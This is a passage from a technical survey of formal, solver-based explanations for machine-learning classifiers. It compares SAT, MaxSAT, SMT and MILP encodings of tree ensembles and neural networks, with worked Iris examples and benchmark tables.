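| 1 | ¬a, d2 → Versicolor | a ∨ ¬d2 ∨ y12 |
| 1 | ¬a, ¬d2 → Virginica | a ∨ d2 ∨ y13 |
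| 2 | d1 → Setosa | ¬d1 ∨ y21 |
| 2 | ¬d1, c → Versicolor | d1 ∨ ¬c ∨ y22 |
| 2 | ¬d1, ¬c → Virginica | d1 ∨ c ∨ y23 |
| 3 | d1 → Setosa | ¬d1 ∨ y31 |
| 3 | ¬d1, d3 → Versicolor | d1 ∨ ¬d3 ∨ y32 |
| 3 | ¬d1, ¬d3 → Virginica | d1 ∨ d3 ∨ y33 |

These clauses make each tree vote for the class its path leads to, but they don't prevent it from also voting for other classes. With the petal width fixed at I1, trees 2 and 3 could each vote for Versicolor as well as Setosa, and Versicolor could get three votes against Setosa's two. The encoding therefore also requires each tree to vote for exactly one class. For any test results, one path in each tree applies, so the vote for that path's class is true and the tree's other votes are false.

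Another encoding, based on the Tseitin transformation, gives every node of the tree a variable that is true if the input reaches that node. An input reaches a child node exactly when it reaches the parent and the parent's test has the result that leads to that child. This is an AND gate, so each edge of the tree takes three clauses with seven literals in total. A further two-literal clause links each leaf to its vote. The table compares the two encodings for a single complete tree, in which every path has the same length.

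| Depth | Leaves | Path clauses | Literals in them | Clauses with named nodes | Literals in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 50 | 114 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 448 | 442 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 11,264 | 7,162 | 16,370 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 22,020,096 | 7,340,026 | 16,777,202 |

Path clauses repeat the tests near the root for every leaf below them, but this adds few literals while the paths are short. In complete trees, naming the nodes saves literals only from depth 15 onwards. In lopsided trees, it saves literals with far fewer leaves. If every test has a leaf on at least one side, a tree with 64 leaves has paths of up to 63 tests. Its path clauses contain 2,143 literals, while the encoding with named nodes still has 1,010.

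The number of clauses grows linearly with the size of the tree, as Izza and colleagues remark, since there is one path clause per leaf. They also say that the number of literals grows exponentially, which is wrong if size means the number of nodes. No path has more tests than the tree has leaves, so the number of literals grows at most quadratically. In a complete tree, the number of literals does grow exponentially with *depth*, but so does the number of clauses, and the tree itself grows almost as fast as its encoding.

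They also conclude that the encoding becomes intractable at depths of about 8 to 10, whatever the solver. Their experiments stop at depth six, and the size of the formula doesn't support such a firm limit. One hundred complete trees of depth ten have 102,400 path clauses with about 1.1 million literals, well within the range of modern SAT solvers. Deep forests may still be hard to explain, but the difficulty would have to come from the search, not from the length of the path clauses.

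### Counting the votes

The remaining part of the formula is a cardinality constraint. Suppose three trees choose between two classes, and y1, y2 and y3 are the votes against the predicted class. A counterexample needs at least two of them. This takes only three clauses:

(y1 ∨ y2) ∧ (y1 ∨ y3) ∧ (y2 ∨ y3)

Each clause requires at least one tree in a particular pair to vote against the prediction. If there were fewer than two such votes, some pair would have none, so its clause would be false.

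The same method fails for large forests. With 100 trees, requiring at least 51 votes means requiring at least one vote from every group of 50 trees. This takes one clause per group, or about 10^29 clauses. No CNF over the vote variables alone can have fewer. An assignment with exactly 50 votes is one vote short, so it must make some clause false. That clause must contain all 50 variables that are 0, because if it omitted one, setting that variable to 1 would give 51 votes and leave the clause false. Each choice of 50 trees therefore needs its own clause.

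Auxiliary variables solve the problem, as they did for the lender with many rules. One method is to build a circuit that sorts the votes so that all the 1s come first. The 51st output is then true exactly when there are at least 51 votes. The building block is a comparator, which takes two bits and outputs their OR followed by their AND. If either input is 1, the first output is 1, and if both are, so is the second. Three comparators sort three votes:

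1. Compare y1 and y2: p = y1 ∨ y2 and q = y1 ∧ y2.
2. Compare q and y3: r = q ∨ y3 and s = q ∧ y3.
3. Compare p and r: u = p ∨ r and v = p ∧ r.

The sorted outputs are u, v and s, so v is true exactly when at least two inputs are true. Computing v doesn't require the gates that output u and s, which leaves four gates. Their Tseitin encoding has 12 clauses, and the unit clause v brings the total to 13, compared with three when the constraint is written directly.

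The sorting network gives a much smaller encoding when there are many votes. The odd-even sorting network sorts each half of its inputs and then merges the two sorted lists. Ji and Darwiche give this construction but apply it to circuits over the features rather than to vote variables. For 100 trees, padding the votes with zeros up to the next power of two gives 128 inputs and 1,471 comparators. With two gates per comparator and three clauses per gate, this gives 8,826 clauses, or half as many with the one-sided encoding. The number of comparators grows roughly as n(log n)².

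Izza and colleagues use cardinality networks, a related design that sorts only as much as the constraint needs. Two of their forests, trained on the datasets threeOf9 and xd6, each have nine features, two classes and 100 trees. Judging by their published node counts, one has 510 leaves and the other 4,194. Their formulas have 4,710 and 8,394 clauses. After subtracting one clause per leaf, both have 4,200 clauses left, which is about what a one-sided sorting network would need. The path clauses grow linearly, but in the smaller forest the vote takes up most of the formula.

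### Ties and more than two classes

With several classes, the predicted class j loses if any other class k beats it, so the solver doesn't have to find the overall winner. To compare j and k in an ensemble of n trees, Izza and colleagues add the number of trees that vote for k to the number that don't vote for j. A tree adds 2 to this total if it votes for k, 0 if it votes for j and 1 if it votes for a third class. The total is therefore n plus k's lead over j, and a single cardinality constraint can test whether it is large enough for k to beat j.

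The bound depends on how the forest breaks ties. Izza and Marques-Silva give a tie to the class that comes first in the order. A class after j therefore needs strictly more votes than j to win, so the total must be at least n + 1, but a class before j needs only a tie, so a total of n is enough.

For the Iris flower, Versicolor beats Setosa if

y12 + y22 + y32 + ¬y11 + ¬y21 + ¬y31 ≥ 4

and the constraint for Virginica has the same form. A counterexample has to satisfy at least one of the two. If the petal width is fixed, I1 makes d1 true, and trees 2 and 3 must vote for Setosa. Each adds nothing to the total, and tree 1 adds at most 2, so neither species can reach 4. Petal width alone therefore guarantees the prediction. If it is free and the other three features are fixed, a width of 1.0 produces three votes for Versicolor. The deletion loop therefore returns {petal width} in any order,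 and this is the only abductive explanation.

The printed version of this example wrongly requires Setosa to get at least two votes, which describes the prediction, not a counterexample. The original flower satisfies that formula, so even the full set of features would fail the check. Requiring Setosa to get fewer than two votes would also be wrong, because a flower with measurements 5.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 2.0 gets one vote for each species, and the tie-breaking rule makes it a Setosa.

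Another slip affects forests with two classes. When the forest predicts the later class, the earlier class needs at least half of the votes to win, but Izza and colleagues round this bound down instead of up. In a forest of three trees, a single vote would count as a win. Their constraint therefore admits false counterexamples when the number of trees is odd, unlike the one Audemard and colleagues used, which missed ties when the number was even. All the majority-vote forests in the experiments have 100 trees, so the rounding does not affect them.

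Ji and Darwiche instead let a tied input belong to every class with the most votes, so the flower above would be a Setosa, a Versicolor and a Virginica at once. An encoder has to follow the model's own rule, because a tie that counts as a counterexample under one rule may be consistent with the prediction under another.

With eleven classes, comparing class j with each of the others would take ten comparisons, each with its own network. Izza and colleagues use only two networks, one for the classes before j in the order and one for those after it. Selector variables let the solver select a class to compare with j and copy that class's votes into the network's inputs. When only one network is needed, the solver can satisfy the other by selecting a dummy class that gets every vote. An extra clause prevents it from selecting the dummy in both networks.

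### When the trees return scores

In the random forests of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, each leaf gives a probability for every class, and the forest averages these across the trees instead of counting votes. Izza and colleagues had to modify the library to get forests that decide by majority. The difference can change a prediction. For the flower with three tied votes, the probabilities from the same three trees add up to 1.00 for Setosa, 1.05 for Versicolor and 0.95 for Virginica, so scikit-learn's rule predicts Versicolor. An explanation based on the majority encoding would therefore apply to a different classifier from the one scikit-learn builds.

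After t trees, a vote count has only t + 1 possible values, so a counting circuit can give each one a variable. Boosted trees instead add up real-valued scores, and the sum may be different for every combination of leaves. Fifty trees with eight leaves each allow 8^50 combinations, or about 10^45. Circuits for binary addition don't need a variable for each possible sum, but a solver can usually deduce little from them until most of their inputs have values.

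SMT solvers avoid the problem by combining propositional logic with a theory such as linear arithmetic. The encoder gives each tree a real-valued variable for its score, and an implication for each path sets that score. Linear equations then sum the scores for each class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* still represents boosted trees this way in 2026.

*Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) keeps the formula propositional and moves the scores into the objective of a MaxSAT problem. The hard clauses describe the features and the trees. For each competing class, the solver maximises that class's score minus the predicted class's score, with the chosen features fixed. If the maximum is negative for every competitor, the chosen features guarantee the prediction. Otherwise, the solver has found an input on which another class scores at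 least as high as the predicted one.

Their example is a boosted-tree model for the Iris data with two trees per species. For a flower with measurements 5.1, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2, the scores are 0.72284 for Setosa, −0.40355 for Versicolor and −0.41645 for Virginica, so the model predicts Setosa. Each variable in the table below stands for a path. When trees for the same species share a path, the encoder adds their scores.

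| Path | Condition | Effect on Virginica's lead over Setosa | Soft clause | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | petal length < 2.45 | −0.72284 | ¬R1 | 0.72284 |
| R2 | petal length ≥ 2.45 | +0.41527 | R2 | 0.41527 |
| R3 | petal length < 4.75 | −0.41645 | ¬R3 | 0.41645 |
| R4 | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width < 1.7 | +0.16249 | R4 | 0.16249 |
| R5 | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width ≥ 1.7 | +0.72452 | R5 | 0.72452 |

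Weights in MaxSAT must be positive, so a loss for taking a path becomes a reward for avoiding it. This raises every total by the same constant, 0.72284 + 0.41645 = 1.13929, which must be subtracted at the end.

If only the petal length of 1.4 is fixed, R1 and R3 are true and the other three are false. None of the soft clauses holds, so Virginica trails by 1.13929. Versicolor gets closer because its trees can contribute up to 0.36131 + 0.27994 = 0.64125, but it still trails by 0.08159. Petal length alone is therefore enough for the prediction. With no features fixed, R2 and R5 can both be true, and Virginica then leads by 1.13979. The only explanation for this flower is {petal length}.

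The check depends only on the sign of the largest lead, so the solver can often stop early. It first tries to satisfy all the soft clauses. Each contradiction it finds shows that it must give up some of their weight, which lowers the upper bound on the lead. The features are sufficient if the bound falls below zero, and insufficient if the solver finds an assignment with a non-negative lead. Contradictions from one call often apply to the next, and reusing them along with the learned clauses made the explainer faster on 98.6% of instances, by an average factor of 2.6.

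This encoding defines each path variable by implications in both directions, which takes more literals than the implications used for votes. A path with d tests needs d + 1 clauses and 3d + 1 literals. A complete tree of depth six needs 1,216 literals, compared with 882 if every node is defined by a Tseitin gate. Giving each node its own variable could therefore make the MaxSAT encoding smaller at depths used in practice.

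Izza and colleagues extended the method to scikit-learn's averaged forests by treating each tree as one scoring tree per class, with the leaf probabilities as scores. Majority voting is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1. The same MaxSAT encoding therefore works for all three kinds of ensemble, although majority-vote forests can still use the SAT encoding.

### How well it works in practice

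Izza and colleagues tested the SAT encoding on 31 public datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 11 classes. Each forest had 100 trees with a maximum depth of three to six. The experiments ran on a dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory. The results for abductive explanations are from the 2021 paper. The table gives the average explanation length and the average time per explanation for six of the datasets.

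| Dataset | Features | Classes | Variables | Clauses | Abductive: length | Abductive: seconds | Contrastive: length | Contrastive: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 9 | 2 | 2,922 | 4,710 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| iris | 4 | 3 | 16,346 | 25,603 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| wpbc | 33 | 2 | 9,078 | 18,675 | 20.1 | 0.65 | 8.2 | 0.14 |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 9,938 | 20,537 | 36.0 | 0.09 | 7.0 | 0.15 |
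| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 36,708 | 70,224 | 35.2 | 2.78 | 10.6 | 0.87 |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 44,523 | 88,696 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 2.1 | 0.87 |

On average, abductive explanations took less than a second to compute for 29 of the 31 datasets, and contrastive explanations took less than a second for all 31. The formula for vowel was the largest, but karhunen took more than twice as long, probably because it has 64 features to test instead of 13. Formula size and number of features don't fully explain the running times, though. The wpbc dataset has a slightly smaller formula and fewer features than sonar, yet its explanations took seven times as long.

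The explanation lengths are less encouraging than the times, because the average explanation fixes 36 of 60 features for sonar and 35 of 64 for karhunen.

For boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues compared MaxSAT with SMT on 21 datasets, using 50 trees per class with a maximum depth of three or four. An abductive explanation took 3.2 seconds on average with MaxSAT and 16.7 with SMT. The slowest took 42 seconds with MaxSAT and nearly 25 minutes with SMT. MaxSAT was faster even though its formulas were much larger. On the vowel dataset, the MaxSAT encoding had 102,611 clauses and the SMT encoding had 5,771 assertions, but SMT took five times as long on average.

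SMT was the fastest method on some of the easier problems. On a thyroid dataset, it was fastest for 80% of the instances, although its average time was slightly worse. In later experiments by Izza and colleagues, it was also about as fast as MaxSAT at computing contrastive explanations for small models, but it was slower or timed out on larger models with many classes.

Izza and colleagues also computed smallest contrastive explanations, and measured how much shorter these are than subset-minimal ones and how much longer they take.

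| Model | Minimal: average size | Minimal: seconds | Smallest: average size | Smallest: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, majority vote | 3.00 | 0.31 | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| Forest, averaged probabilities | 3.31 | 3.51 | 1.66 | 18.10 |
| Boosted trees | 1.88 | 1.30 | 1.52 | 4.30 |

For boosted trees, the two explanations had the same size in 82.6% of cases, so the extra search usually didn't find a shorter one. Its main benefit was to reduce the share of explanations with five or more features from 7.5% to 0.7%.

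A solver can also use a forest's clauses to test for bias. Izza and colleagues encoded two copies of the forest and had the solver look for two people who differ only in protected attributes, such as race or gender, but get different predictions. The solver found such pairs for forests trained on the Adult, COMPAS and Ricci datasets, which concern income, reoffending and promotions. The Ricci forest had such pairs even though it was 100% accurate on its test data. The solver proved that none exist for a forest trained on German credit data. Each test took less than half a second.

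All these ensembles are fairly small. Izza and colleagues tried between 30 and 200 trees and found that 100 gave the best accuracy for majority-vote forests, so larger ones would not have helped on these datasets. They recommend the method for depths of up to six and up to 100 trees per class, which they call the standard configuration for most software. Six is the default depth in XGBoost, which they used for boosted trees, but scikit-learn's random forests have no depth limit unless the user sets one, so a forest trained with those defaults can be far deeper than any in the experiments.

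Dropping some features before calling a solver can reduce the work for larger models. Izza and colleagues describe a method for boosted trees, published by Gilles Audemard and co-authors in 2023, that finds the worst score each tree could contribute if a feature could take any value. If the predicted class still wins when these worst scores are added together, the method drops the feature. The test is fast and safe, but it can keep unnecessary features because the worst cases in different trees may require contradictory values. Adding the test to the MaxSAT explainer typically saved a few seconds, and more on datasets with thousands of binary features.

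*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses another type of solver, which finds solutions that satisfy rules stated by the programmer. For random forests, Ji and Darwiche still considered SAT and MaxSAT encodings the state of the art in February 2026 for the number of trees they can handle, although their own method compiles the forest instead.

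## Encoding neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The last layer has one neuron per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest output. Many networks then convert these outputs to probabilities, but encodings omit this step because it doesn't change which output is highest.

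A neural network consists mostly of arithmetic, unlike a decision tree, whose tests translate easily into clauses. The choice of encoding therefore depends on how well the solver handles sums.

### Binarised networks

In a binarised neural network, the weights and the signals between neurons are all −1 or 1. Such networks save memory and power on small devices, and they also suit SAT solvers. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) translated them into clauses without approximation in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*.

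A neuron with inputs x1, …, xn and weights a1, …, an outputs 1 if

a1x1 + … + anxn ≥ C

and −1 otherwise. The threshold C absorbs the bias and a rescaling step called batch normalisation. Since the sum is an integer, C can be rounded up to an integer too. (If the rescaling factor is negative, the inequality points the other way.)

Each product is 1 if the input matches its weight and −1 if it doesn't. With k matches among the n inputs, the sum is k − (n − k) = 2k − n, so the neuron outputs 1 exactly when k ≥ (n + C)/2. If 1 means true and −1 means false, an input x with weight 1 matches when x is true, and one with weight −1 matches when ¬x is true. The neuron can therefore be encoded as a cardinality constraint: it outputs 1 exactly when at least D of these n literals are true, where D is (n + C)/2 rounded up.

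One neuron in the paper has weights 1 and −1, and its bias and rescaling give the condition x1 − x2 ≥ −1.27. The threshold rounds up to −1, so D = ⌈(2 − 1)/2⌉ = 1. At least one of x1 and ¬x2 must therefore be true, which means the neuron computes x1 ∨ ¬x2.

The encoder handles the last layer similarly. It compares two classes by subtracting one class's sum from the other's. Inputs with the same weight for both classes cancel out, and the others count double, which again leaves a cardinality constraint.

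In a random forest, the encoder only has to assert that enough trees vote against the prediction. A neuron's output feeds the next layer, where some weights are positive and others negative, so its variable needs a definition in both directions. Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter, in which the variable r(i,j) is true if at least j of the first i literals are true:

r(i,j) ↔ (l_i ∧ r(i−1,j−1)) ∨ r(i−1,j)

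The right-hand side has the same form as the lender's rule, and the definition takes four clauses. The last variable, r(n,D), is the neuron's output.

The network in the experiments has a layer of 200 neurons followed by three layers of 100, so each of the 100 neurons in the second layer has 200 inputs. If the thresholds are near 100, each counter has 20,000 variables, about half of which can affect the result. That makes roughly 40,000 clauses per neuron and 4 million for the layer. Sorting networks would need about 2.3 million clauses for the same layer. The first layer, which has 784 pixels as inputs, would need over 120 million clauses with counters.

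Narodytska and colleagues report much smaller formulas, averaging 5 million clauses and 1.4 million variables. They tested robustness, meaning whether changing each pixel by a few grey levels could change the class. Their network first turns every pixel black or white, so a small change flips few pixels, and the others presumably became constants that simplified the formula. An entailment check that lets some pixels take any value would lose much of this simplification. For the smallest change tested, the SAT solver determined robustness for 180 of 200 handwritten digits within five minutes each, compared with 130 for an integer programming solver.

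A SAT solver can also handle cardinality constraints without encoding them as clauses. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, extended a solver to store each constraint directly and keep a running count of its true and false literals. This made it more than a hundred times faster than the unmodified solver. They also trained their networks to have sparse weights and low thresholds. Verifying these networks was between 338 and 2,441 times faster than verifying real-valued networks of the same architecture with a leading exact verifier.

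### ReLU networks and their switches

Most networks have real-valued weights. A common choice for the function after the sum is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, illustrate their method with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

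p = h1 + h2, q = h1 − h2

Here x1 ranges from 0 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.5. At the instance (0.7, 0.2), p is 1.4 and q is 0.4, so the network predicts class P. The difference p − q is always 2h2, so p exceeds q exactly when x1 > x2. Otherwise the two outputs are equal, and Gomes and colleagues count a tie as a counterexample.

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues encoded each ReLU with a yes/no variable that works as a switch. For h2, the constraints are:

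- x1 − x2 = h2 − s2, with h2 ≥ 0 and s2 ≥ 0
- if z2 = 1, then h2 ≤ 0
- if z2 = 0, then s2 ≤ 0

The variable h2 holds the positive part of the sum and s2 the negative part. The switch z2 forces one of them to be 0. Without it, a sum of 0.5 could be split into h2 = 3.5 and s2 = 3, and the solver would find false counterexamples.

A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver handles linear constraints over both real and yes/no variables. Once every switch has a value, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy. The switches make the full problem hard because n neurons have 2^n possible settings. The solver can usually rule out many settings at once, but it must exclude them all to confirm an explanation.

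A network that uses whole numbers could instead be written as logic gates and Tseitin-encoded. Suppose the weights and signals have eight bits each. Multiplying a signal by a fixed weight means adding shifted copies of the signal, one for each 1 in the weight. A weight has four 1s on average, so the multiplication takes three additions, each using about eight one-bit adders. Adding the product to the running total takes about 20 more. A one-bit adder has five gates and 17 clauses, so each weight needs about 750 clauses.

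For 784 pixels and 20 hidden neurons, the first layer alone would take nearly 12 million clauses, whereas the MILP encoding has 20 binary variables, one per neuron. ReLU accounts for few of the clauses, because the circuit needs only one AND gate per bit to set negative sums to 0. In MILP, ReLU is harder to handle than the sums, which are linear.

A SAT solver could load 12 million clauses, but long chains of adders are as hard for it to handle in neural networks as in boosted trees. Narodytska and colleagues rejected a direct translation of integer arithmetic even for binarised networks, and expected weights with more bits to be harder still. MILP treats the network's numbers as exact, although the network rounds them when it runs.

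### What the 2019 experiment could explain

Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features. Computing an explanation with a MILP solver took between 0.06 and 0.85 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. An SMT solver was usually slower, and on one dataset it didn't finish within the half-hour limit. The average explanation contained 28.5% of the features for congressional votes but about 87% for types of glass, and for some inputs no feature could be dropped.

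Ignatiev and colleagues also trained four neural networks on the votes and explained their predictions for one record. The networks' explanations contained three to five votes, while the shortest explanations of Shih and colleagues' Bayesian classifier for the same record contained nine. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalise better. But the models compute different functions, and a short explanation may only mean that a network ignores most of the votes.

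For the handwritten digits, an explanation took 52.86 seconds on average with MILP, even though the networks had only 15 or 20 hidden neurons, and the SMT solvers didn't produce any within an hour. Each explanation required 784 solver calls, one per pixel, so a MILP call took less than 0.07 seconds on average. The number of pixels was therefore as much of an obstacle as the difficulty of each check.

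### Explanations that hold only near the instance

One way to make the checks easier is to ask for less. A neighbourhood-restricted explanation covers only inputs in which no feature differs from the instance by more than a chosen distance ε. A set X is then a weak explanation if

∀x. (|x_i − v_i| ≤ ε for every feature i) ∧ (⋀_{i∈X} x_i = v_i) → κ(x) = c

If pixels range from 0 to 1, setting ε = 1 recovers the original definition. A weak explanation still remains one when features are added, so the deletion algorithm still works and the duality with contrastive explanations still holds.

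The two-input network shows how much ε matters. For (0.7, 0.2), the class is safe as long as x1 stays above x2.

| ε | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|
| below 0.25 | the empty set |
| from 0.25 to just below 0.5 | {1} and {2} |
| 0.5 or more | {1} |

Below 0.25, the two values cannot become equal even if both change. Between 0.25 and 0.5, fixing either one is enough to keep them different. From 0.5 upwards, x1 can fall to 0.2, so fixing x2 is no longer enough.

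This definition allows the use of robustness verifiers, which researchers have spent years making faster. A verifier takes an interval for each feature and tests whether any input within those intervals is classified differently. Shrinking the intervals of the features in X to single points turns this test into an entailment check. Under the same definition, a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that an attacker could alter, each by at most ε, to change the class.

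VeriX and its successor VeriX+, both by Min Wu and colleagues, take this approach. According to *FAME*, VeriX+ uses the exact verifier Marabou and tries to free features in batches, splitting a batch in half when the check fails. *FAME* describes VeriX+ as the best earlier compromise between explanation size and speed.

Limiting changes to ε makes the guarantee much weaker. With ε = 0.05, it covers a grey pixel outside the explanation becoming slightly lighter or darker, but not turning black. An explanation stays valid for a smaller ε, but not necessarily for a larger one. If the network is robust around the instance, the explanation is empty, and the user learns nothing about why the network predicted that class. *FAME* therefore excludes robust inputs from its averages.

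### Bounds instead of exact answers

A faster check estimates the highest and lowest output of each neuron. In the two-input network, suppose x1 stays at 0.7 and x2 varies from 0.2 to 0.5. Then h1 lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and h2 between 0.2 and 0.5. Adding and subtracting these limits gives a range of 1.1 to 1.7 for p and 0.4 to 1.0 for q. Since p is always higher than q, x2 can be dropped without calling a solver.

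These intervals can be too wide. If x2 could go up to 0.6, the same calculation would give at least 1.0 for p and at most 1.2 for q. The test would be inconclusive, although x1 is still larger than x2 and P still wins. The calculation uses the lowest value of h1 for p and the highest for q, but h1 cannot have both values at once.

Such an over-approximation includes every output the network can produce, and possibly some it can't. As with the worst-case scores for boosted trees, a feature that passes the test can safely be dropped, but one that fails may still be superfluous. A deletion loop that relies on bounds alone therefore returns a weak abductive explanation. Albarghouthi distinguishes this approximate verification from exact, or complete, verification.

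Gomes and colleagues calculate bounds first and call a MILP solver only when the bounds are inconclusive, so their explanations are still minimal. The bounds also make the problem easier to solve, because a neuron whose sum is always positive or always negative needs no switch. Depending on the network, this removed between 32% and 68% of the switches.

The bounds must not be too tight, or the solver will miss real counterexamples. The published example contains such an error. With x1 free and x2 = 0.2, it gives p an upper bound of 1.0, but p is 1.4 at the instance itself.

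Their explanations cover the whole feature space, like those from 2019. The table gives the average time per explanation, calculated from their totals.

| Dataset | Features | Network | MILP alone (s) | With bounds (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60 | 8 layers of 12 neurons | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| Digits | 64 | 3 layers of 8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Digits | 64 | 6 layers of 12 | 19.5 | 2.1 |
| MNIST | 784 | 4 layers of 8 | 73 | 122 |
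| MNIST | 784 | 6 layers of 8 | 459 | 126 |

On the last network, the time spent in the solver fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, but the 20 explanations still took 2,513 seconds in total. Calculating bounds and refining constraints now takes up almost all of the running time, although Gomes and colleagues call this overhead minimal. A faster implementation of these steps might therefore help more than a faster solver.

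### Freeing many features at once

Checking features one at a time is slow for images, but combining the results of separate checks isn't safe. For example, in the two-input network with ε = 0.3, either feature can be freed while the other stays fixed, but the two can't be freed together.

*FAME* solves this problem with bounds that are linear in the inputs. For each rival class, a linear formula limits how far that class's score can exceed the predicted class's score. The formula gives a safety margin at the instance, and freeing a feature reduces that margin by at most a known amount. A batch of features can be freed together if the sum of these maximum reductions stays within the margin for every rival class.

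Choosing the largest such batch is a knapsack problem, so *FAME* uses a greedy rule that repeatedly takes the feature whose largest share of any margin is smallest. In one example, the margins for two rival classes are 10 and 20, and three features use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of these margins. Their largest shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so the rule takes the third feature and then the first. It stops there because adding the second would bring the total for the first rival to 12, which exceeds the margin of 10.

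The linear formulas are loose when every pixel can vary at once. *FAME* therefore recalculates them assuming that only a limited number of further pixels vary, frees a batch no larger than that number, and repeats. The result is still valid because the formulas cover every input in which only the freed pixels change. An optional final run of VeriX+ makes the explanation minimal.

The experiments used handwritten digits with ε = 0.05 and the ten most common traffic signs in a German dataset with ε = 0.01. The fully connected networks have 20 hidden neurons. The convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, have about 840 and 1,100 hidden neurons, based on the sizes of their layers.

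| Network | VeriX+: size | VeriX+: seconds | Bounds only: size | Bounds only: seconds | Bounds, then VeriX+: size | Bounds, then VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 | 13.9 | 225.1 | 8.8 | 224.4 | 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 | 56.7 | 122.1 | 5.6 | 113.5 | 33.8 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 5.3 | 332.7 | 9.3 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 7.4 | 322.4 | 138.1 |

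On three of the four networks, the bounds alone gave smaller explanations than VeriX+, even though only VeriX+ aims for minimal ones. This can happen because the two methods free features in different orders. VeriX+ found smaller explanations on the fully connected network for signs, so the paper's claim that the bounds give consistently smaller ones is too strong. The final run of VeriX+ removed about nine features on one network and fewer than one on the others. The over-approximation therefore added few superfluous features on networks of this size.

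The largest network in *FAME* is ResNet-2B, a small residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers. It has roughly 6,000 neurons and sorts colour photographs of 1,024 pixels into ten classes. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. With ε = 2/255, a single round of FAME's bounds freed only 5.5 pixels on average. Repeated refinement freed 476, but took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU.

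The paper reports that the full procedure, which adds one more step to this refinement, frees an average of only 241 pixels, and it doesn't reconcile the two figures. The explanations therefore fix either about 548 or about 783 of the 1,024 pixels. Nobody can tell how many of the fixed pixels are superfluous without an exact method that can handle the network.

### Smaller networks and fixed switches

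Another way to save work is to shrink the network before checking it. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) does this with abstraction and refinement, a technique from program verification. The abstraction is a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original, so any set of features that guarantees the class for the smaller network also guarantees it for the original. If the smaller network is too coarse to confirm a set, the method restores some detail and tries again. This procedure provably ends with a minimal explanation, which bounds alone do not guarantee.

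*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead fixes whether neurons are active, which amounts to setting their switches in advance. It can then use Craig interpolation, which extracts a formula from a proof that two statements contradict each other, using only the variables they share. Here the instance's feature values contradict the claim that the network predicts another class, and the shared variables are the features. For the two-input network, the explanation could be x1 > x2, which describes the decision better than a fixed value such as x1 = 0.7. The method applies to convolutional and residual networks and, according to the paper, can explain deep networks that earlier logic-based techniques couldn't handle.

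### Explaining with prototypes instead of pixels

An explanation made of 548 pixels is of little use to most people. Prototype networks allow explanations that use parts of an image instead of single pixels. They compare these parts with prototypes, which are typical image parts taken from the training data, and add up the similarities to get a score for each class. For example, a network might classify a bird as a cardinal because its head resembles the head of a cardinal in the training set.

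Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) compute formal explanations for these networks in *Beyond L2*. The first part of the network converts each part of the image into a list of numbers, a point in the latent space. An abductive latent explanation is a set of statements about how similar these points are to certain prototypes. It is valid if every latent representation that satisfies the statements gets the same class.

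Simple geometry can replace a solver. If a point is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, the point must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from B. Known similarities therefore limit the unknown ones, and so limit the score of each class. The algorithm adds statements until no other class can have the highest score, then removes the unnecessary ones.

An even simpler version lists the most similar prototypes in order. No unlisted prototype can be more similar to the image than the last one on the list, which may be enough to determine the class.

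| Network | Dataset | Method | Average size | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 102 kinds of flower | ordered list | 199 | 0.3 |
| ProtoPNet | 102 kinds of flower | triangle inequality | 5,273 | 60 |
| PIP-Net | 37 breeds of pet | prototypes with weight for the class, plus others as needed | 30 | 0.08 |
| PIP-Net | 200 species of bird | ordered list | 18 | 1.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 200 species of bird | intersecting spheres | 1,349 | 2,447 |

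The explanation sizes in the table are not all comparable, because the geometric methods count pairs, each made up of an image part and a prototype. PIP-Net gets short explanations partly because most of its prototypes have zero weight for most classes. For two other architectures, the geometric methods timed out on the bird images.

Because the method never encodes the front of the network, that part can be any size, but the guarantee doesn't extend to pixels. It doesn't specify which changes to the image would preserve the similarities, so someone worried about tampering would still need a pixel-based explanation. The guarantee also covers latent representations that no real image produces, which may make the explanations longer than necessary.

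### The largest networks so far

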